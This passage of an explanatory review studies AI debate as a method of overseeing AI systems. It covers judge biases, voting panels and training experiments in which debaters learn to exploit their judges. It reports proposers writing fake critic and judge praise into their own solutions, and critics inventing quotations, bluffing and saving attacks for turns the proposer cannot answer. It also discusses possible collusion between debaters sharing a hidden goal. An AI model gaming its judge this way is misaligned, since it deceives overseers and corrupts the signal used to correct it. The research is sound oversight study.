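The smallest models lost accuracy largely because they favoured whichever argument they read first. After a debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Showing every debate in both orders balances out this bias, but it can't make the model use the knowledge it ignored.

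To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told the models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% with a true belief and lowering it from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both, rising from 4% to 20% with a false belief. These results may reflect role-play more than persuasion, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

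*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion that debate would help only judges above some minimum level of ability. The three small models fit this suggestion, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't. Carro and colleagues wonder whether it was too close in ability to the debaters to gain from them. This is a guess, because there were only eight models and no direct control over the gap in ability.

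### Why three judges might beat one

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this should help. Suppose that three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Larger panels do better, but if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less reliable than a single judge.

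| Number of independent judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |

The calculation depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges always err in the same debates, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. If a trick fools every judge in a fifth of debates, a panel of any size can be right at most 80% of the time.

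*When Consensus Acquits* examines how a unanimous vote to convict can be a reason to doubt guilt. Each further vote to convict makes guilt more likely if the judges are independent, but not necessarily if someone may have bribed or misled them all. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, is said to have acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to convict. The practical lesson for AI debates is only that agreement among ten copies of one model provides little more evidence than one copy's verdict.

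### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each panel would have voted. By simple majority, 43.1% of panels were correct before the debate and 62.5% after it. The results were slightly better when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each. Under this rule, 45.8% of panels were correct before the debate and 65.3% after it.

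Most of this improvement came from the debate, and voting magnified it. The individual judges in these panels gained 13 points, while the panels gained 20. Voting made the panels less accurate than their members before the debate, when more than half of the judges were wrong, and more accurate afterwards, when more than half were right. Voting added about 5 points after the debate, when panels were right roughly 65% of the time and single judges 60%. The 65% is very close to Condorcet's figure for independent judges, but with 72 panels the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

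Voting also helped little when panel members shared a mistake. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 44% of the time when most members had started with a false general belief, compared with 86% when most had started with a true one.

AISI has proposed weighting human judgments by confidence when training AI systems, and these results give the idea some support. Doing the same with AI judges would be risky, because those that Carro and colleagues had given a false belief were more confident when wrong than when right.

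Other participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four, for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

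### When discussion helps

Other research makes it surprising that talking achieved so little. Psychologists often use puzzles like this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Someone who sees this can usually convince everyone else in a minute.

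Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier asked whether groups solve such problems through good arguments or by following their most confident member. They gave people working alone an argument against their own answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the rest, even when somebody else was more confident. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a correct but counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

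The right answer to the Linda puzzle wins because anyone can check the argument for it. A judge who is right about whether the United States banned supersonic flights in 1973 has no equally decisive argument, because reasoning alone can't settle the question. Juries are often in the same position. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of American juries in the 1960s, the verdict matched the first-ballot majority about nine times in ten.

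Discussion can also fail when each person knows something different. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, though together the four knew them all. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, because members mostly talked about what everyone already knew. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod analyzed 65 such studies and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than fully informed groups.

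Judges who have all read the same debate can't have this problem with its contents. But a developer might divide a very long transcript among several judges to save time. If one judge read about the electrician's warning and another about the loan that required the insurance policy, each might fail to mention what she had read. It would probably help to ask each judge to report what was in her part of the transcript before anyone gave an opinion.

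Hastie, Penrod and Pennington filmed 69 mock juries for *Inside the Jury* (1983) and described two styles of deliberation. Verdict-driven juries vote early, and members then argue for the side they have taken. Evidence-driven juries go through the testimony first and vote late. The evidence-driven juries took longer and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. But the juries chose their own style, and more careful jurors may have preferred to start with the evidence, so the comparison only modestly supports a rule against early votes.

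Discussion can also distort jurors' memory of the evidence. Psychologists showed 124 mock jurors a murder trial and then a transcript of other jurors deliberating. Some transcripts contained six false details that favoured the prosecution. Readers of these transcripts misremembered the details as part of the trial, and those who did so most often were the most likely to convict. Taking notes did not prevent these errors.

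Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, goes further and argues that jurors should vote without deliberating, partly because discussion destroys the independence that Condorcet's calculation depends on. This seems too strong for problems with checkable answers, where one member can correct the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* says that discussion works best when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. A panel of judges can meet both conditions more easily than a pair of debaters. When nobody on the panel can prove the answer to a factual question, separate votes look safer.

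### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three or seven AI judges, some with a true general belief and the rest with a false one. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, with a different demographic persona for each judge.

No way of combining the judges significantly improved their accuracy over the whole process. With three copies of Claude as judges, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it under a majority vote, and from 52.5% to 55.3% under a weighted vote. Using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%, partly because Carro and colleagues counted the few panels that never agreed as wrong.

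In three-judge panels of Claude copies without a consensus rule, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. Which minority judges changed their answers mattered more than how often they did.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
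| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, made up of copies of the same judge, a judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. The difference between mixed and uniform panels may be due to chance with three judges, but there is strong evidence for it with seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the debate had lowered it beforehand, so the net gain was only 3 points.

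Carro and colleagues can't say whether mixing models or mixing personas made the difference. Perhaps neither kind of variety was needed, and the mixed panels just included some models that knew more and argued better.

### Mistakes that a debater can look for

Debaters can learn during training to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, which makes these more dangerous than random ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic mistakes as a weak point of debate. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy.

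In recursive debate, a small weakness in the judge can be enough to produce a wrong ruling. Suppose the warehouse owner's list of 1,024 items is entirely correct, but the judge misreads the ten invoices that are in euros. If she checked an item at random, she would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest insurer can challenge a half that contains a euro invoice in each round, so that after ten rounds the judge looks at that invoice and wrongly rules against the owner.

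Three judges who all misread euros would not help him either. But suppose each of three judges independently misreads a random 1% of the invoices. A majority would then misread an invoice only if at least two judges did, which happens for about 0.03% of invoices. The chance that the list contains at least one such invoice is about one in four. With seven judges, it falls to about 1 in 3,000. This benefit is much larger than Condorcet's calculation gives for ordinary errors, and it is the best argument for diverse juries.

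Unfortunately, judges tend to share weaknesses. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges of whether answers are correct, tried every three-judge combination of five strong judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. When judges discussed their verdicts, they were less accurate than the strongest of them was alone.

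Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges also tend to err in the same direction, by accepting wrong answers. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and debate format they examined, at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind. A jury drawn from such judges would keep most of that leniency, especially if its members tend to summarise the debaters' claims instead of checking them.

People share weaknesses too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference could be partly due to some stories being harder. If the speaking order did affect the judges, adding more people who read the debate in the same order would not remove the effect.

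How a jury combines its verdicts also matters. *ROPOLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that when a jury averages its AI judges' scores, a single consistently biased judge can distort the result, however large the jury. The paper replaces the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme scores. For example, if six judges give an answer 5 out of 10 and a seventh, who praises everything, gives it 10, the average rises to 5.7 but the median stays at 5. Such an estimate protects against one odd judge, but not against a bias that most of the jury shares.

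The theoretical case for diverse juries is therefore promising, but there is little experimental evidence for it. Carro and colleagues found that mixing judges helped them discuss a debate, but they didn't test votes by mixed panels, which would come closest to the calculation with the invoices. The experimenters also chose the statements that the debaters argued for. A dishonest debater that could choose its own claims would look for ones that most of the jury gets wrong, and it is hard to tell from a jury's average accuracy how many such claims there are.

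## Debate rules when the debaters are trained to win

A debate rule can pass every test with untrained debaters and still fail once the debaters learn from the verdicts. Suppose an untrained critic falsely reports a catastrophic error in one of every hundred critiques, and the judge always believes it. The problem would barely show up in tests. But reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI models, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If each training step multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.5, the critic would raise one in 97% of its critiques after 20 steps. Training can turn any gap in the rules into a strategy like this without anyone planning it.

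In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge gives the rewards instead of people or an answer key, so a model can earn them by judge hacking, or exploiting the judge's systematic errors. These exploits may also generalise to new problems more easily than skill does. In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, using rewards from either an AI judge or an answer key, and then tested them on new problems. Rewards from the judge held up much better than rewards from the answer key, probably because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics.

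### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, because developers won't have an answer key for the tasks where they most need debate.

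The study compared three formats, A, AB and ABA. In A, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In AB, a critic attacks the solution before the judge decides. In ABA, the proposer also rebuts the critic before the judge decides. One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each, and could reason privately before each turn.

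The judge assessed each transcript eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The two rewards always added up to one, so the debate was effectively zero-sum. A critic that lost the debate still earned some reward for winning one or two votes.

The table shows the highest accuracy that the proposer's solutions reached on new problems. In the last row, the rewards came from the answer key, so its accuracy is a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

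| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a small absolute gain of about 2 percentage points. The comparison rests on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of over 99% that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

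More importantly, without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising after accuracy peaked, while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment is much riskier than one whose accuracy levels off.

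Some of the delay in judge hacking may, however, reflect slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A run without a critic at the same learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower learning.

### Solutions that praise themselves

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's approval into its own solutions. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile, one at a time, during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the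 secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the older letters. The proposer also called its solution an "Easy win" and added remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised its logic, and the real judge accepted the solution.

About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

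With a critic, late solutions no longer showed these tricks, though they still took shortcuts. In one debate, the proposer based its answer on the smallest value that a formula seemed to allow for the sum of three positive numbers. The critic explained, within its 100-word limit, that no three suitable numbers add up to that value, and the judge rejected the solution. At other times, the critic quibbled about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

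### Word limits on the critic

None of this worked without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that the accuracy of the solutions collapsed in the preliminary runs where long critiques won almost every debate. This is to be expected, because when the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

Apart from the judge's bias toward length, the order of turns may have helped the critic. The critic can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack the critic might make. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this advantage because it forces the proposer to write solutions that are convincing from the start.

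The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. All three limits restored the balance, and peak accuracy was similar at each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis, and occasionally dominated, but the solutions stayed accurate. The experiments therefore don't show which limit is best, or how far above 150 words a limit can go before the balance is lost.

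The 150-word limit on critiques may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error in a long solution, and the proposer can then earn rewards for the error. The solutions had no word limit, so a proposer might also benefit because refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. They suggest that a stronger judge might allow longer critiques.

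Other changes to the rules failed. The proposer learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed them one at a time. The judge preferred solutions for reasons besides correctness, and comparisons rewarded the proposer more efficiently for appealing to those preferences. Requiring the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The researchers hoped small steps would be easier to check, but the format may have made the model worse at reasoning. In preliminary debates, allowing draws was no better than having no critic.

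### Instructions that training overrode

Training may override a rule that exists only in a debater's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told most of their critics to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that mattered. But the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against every solution.

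Training also overrode bad instructions. In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the remark "I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It eventually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, because correct solutions won more often. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, as the researchers say. A model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal might be harder to correct than one that was simply told to misbehave.

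One way to encourage honesty is to reward critics for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key and a fixed proposer, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so its main difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Because this method needs an answer key, developers could use it only on tasks with known answers and would have to hope that the critic's honesty carried over to other tasks.

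### Rebuttals, bluff and a weaker judge

With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit in preliminary runs. To see whether a weaker judge would need it more, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The verdicts of this weakened judge, which was unlikely to be able to solve the problems by itself, stayed reliable longest with a critique and a rebuttal, followed by a critique alone, then neither. The accuracy of the solutions followed the same order. With a rebuttal, solutions under the weakened judge were almost as accurate as those under the standard judge with only a critique.

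The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and write in capital letters. The proposer learned to answer with capitals, bold text and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than when it heard only the critic. Perhaps the rebuttal helped mainly by making the judge less willing to believe a confident critic, since the debaters did not reason more carefully in their later turns.

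One debate from about a third of the way through training shows how this might work. The proposer solved an equation correctly. The critic urged the judge to examine one step but did not name a mistake. The proposer replied, accurately, that the step was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The rebuttal gave the judge an answer to a vague suspicion, though it added no new mathematics.

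Kenton and colleagues argue that dishonest critiques are acceptable if the solutions improve, because they intend to keep only the proposer's first turn after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side of a case as strongly as possible. This argument is reasonable if developers use debate only for training, but it would be a poor defence of using these critics to check a finished system's work. Training also rewards the same model for writing accurate solutions as a proposer and for bluffing as a critic, and it is unclear whether the bluffing would spread to the model's other work.

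### Three experiments with different results

Other studies of debaters that try harder to win have had varied results. At about the same time as Kenton and colleagues, another team trained Qwen models to debate mathematics problems. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting the most successful of many arguments. Two years earlier, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had trained a small model to debate stories that the judge could not read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

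| Experiment | Main debater | Main judge | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hard competition mathematics | Accuracy of solutions and reliability of the judge |
| Qwen experiment | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B | Easier competition mathematics | Accuracy of solutions and reliability of the judge |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-35B | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs | Accuracy of selected solutions |
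| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | Questions about hidden stories | Accuracy of the judge |

The last column explains some of the disagreement. If a proposer chooses its own answer, training can make its answers more accurate, and the judge's verdicts matter only as a way to achieve that. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so training could only make their debaters better at defending them, and the natural measure was whether the judge became more accurate.

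### Better solutions from a worse judge

In the Qwen experiment, the solutions became more accurate during training, and with the weak judge they improved more when there was a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate.

One version of the debate had four turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement from the critic. The critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Untrained debaters might never have tried this. Requiring both sides to write their final statements simultaneously would prevent the critic from having the last word, but it could still make a false accusation that the proposer had no chance to answer.

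The solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the proposer still has an incentive to get the answer right. A strong bias toward rejection does less damage than losing the ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, at least if the developer cares only about the solutions.

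Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think the other team limited the model's written reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. Their own problems were harder to solve and to critique, so their debaters had more to gain from learning mathematics. The word limits on debaters probably mattered too, since they were designed to prevent the kind of judge hacking that the Qwen critic learned.

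When a copy of the Qwen model acted as judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and adding a critic no longer made a clear difference to the solutions. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct from incorrect solutions. But the Qwen results come from a single training run for each format and judge, so small differences between formats may be due to chance.

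### Selection as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment generates 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then looks at which ones win. Choosing the best of ten solutions puts more pressure on the judge than choosing one at random, much as further training would. The full procedure costs about $500 per problem, but it lets researchers strengthen one debater at a time without training a new model.

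When Arcadia Alignment selected programming solutions by the judge's approval alone, approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference compared with choosing one at random. Arcadia Alignment also gave proposers extra thinking time, to check whether debate helped only by adding more text. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming problems and puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

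Arcadia Alignment's finding about critics seems to conflict with preliminary results from Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that doesn't learn was no better than no critic. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment used selection, which starts afresh on each problem, whereas a proposer in training can learn one trick that fools an unchanging critic on thousands of problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across problems, the kind that training seems most likely to find. Its estimates are also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

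A critic can lead a judge to the right conclusion for a false reason. In one of the published examples, a program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. The simplest test is a row of three points, starting in the middle. The first move always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average, so the answer is five, but the program's formula gives six. In one critique, the critic miscalculated the answer as six, found no counterexample and left the judge 59% confident in the program. In the most damaging critique, the critic miscalculated it as four and declared that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

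The second critique was right that the program was wrong, but its counterexample was also false. Arcadia Alignment presents this critique as a case where a stronger critic successfully calculated a counterexample. A critic trained on this verdict would learn that stating a number confidently is enough to win, even if the calculation is wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without working through the problem, so it had little chance of noticing the error. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before answering on the programming problems, the overall results changed little.

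### What earlier debaters learned

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, each debater argued for an assigned answer over two turns, with both sides speaking simultaneously in each turn. The judge had been trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates, but not on the correct answers to the test questions. Its accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training lone consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

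After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, and by the end 98% of what they quoted in their second turn had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the arguments on a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the original judge, while the debaters had learned arguments that worked more generally.

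To find out which part of a debate mattered, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate's advantage over a single consultant came mostly from showing the judge the case for both answers. Letting each side read the other's argument, which only the debate allowed, added at most 2 points. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, as after two-turn debates. The opponent may have helped more during training, by making unsupported claims less likely to win, than by replying in the debate.

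In the 2023 experiment at Anthropic that allowed no replies, training improved the judge, but stronger debaters did not clearly help it. The judge was considerably less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other, so it may need debaters who are evenly matched as well as capable. The judge learned from correct answers, which developers won't have for most of the work they want debate to supervise.

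### Rules that nobody has tested under training

The training experiments all used questions with known answers. A research plan or an essay has no answer key, and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which is not used in training, as the correct answers. This would make experiments possible, but the powerful judge might share some blind spots with the weaker judge used in training, and debaters could then seem to improve by exploiting them.

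Mathematics may also have made the critic's job harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so finding a faulty step wasn't enough. A critic might be more useful in a task where any serious flaw is a reason for rejection.

None of these experiments used people as judges during training. Training needs huge numbers of verdicts, and people are too slow to provide them, especially if a single attempt at a task runs to millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues expect people to design the rules and audit the results while AI systems do the judging. Debaters trained against an AI judge might still learn tricks that work on people, or lose the ability to persuade people of the truth, and researchers would have to test for both.

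Researchers have never tested most of the proposed rules for AI debate against debaters trained to exploit them. There seem to be no published training experiments with cross-examination of earlier copies of a debater, questions from the judge or diverse juries. Prover-estimator debate, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims, is an exception. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under these rules to answer checkable questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

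Training also has to begin with debaters that try to win. If two copies of a model already shared a hidden goal, they could collude to fool the judge, and no rule about the length or order of their turns would force them to expose each other. Kenton and colleagues therefore start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and try to train them in a way that prevents collusion from arising.
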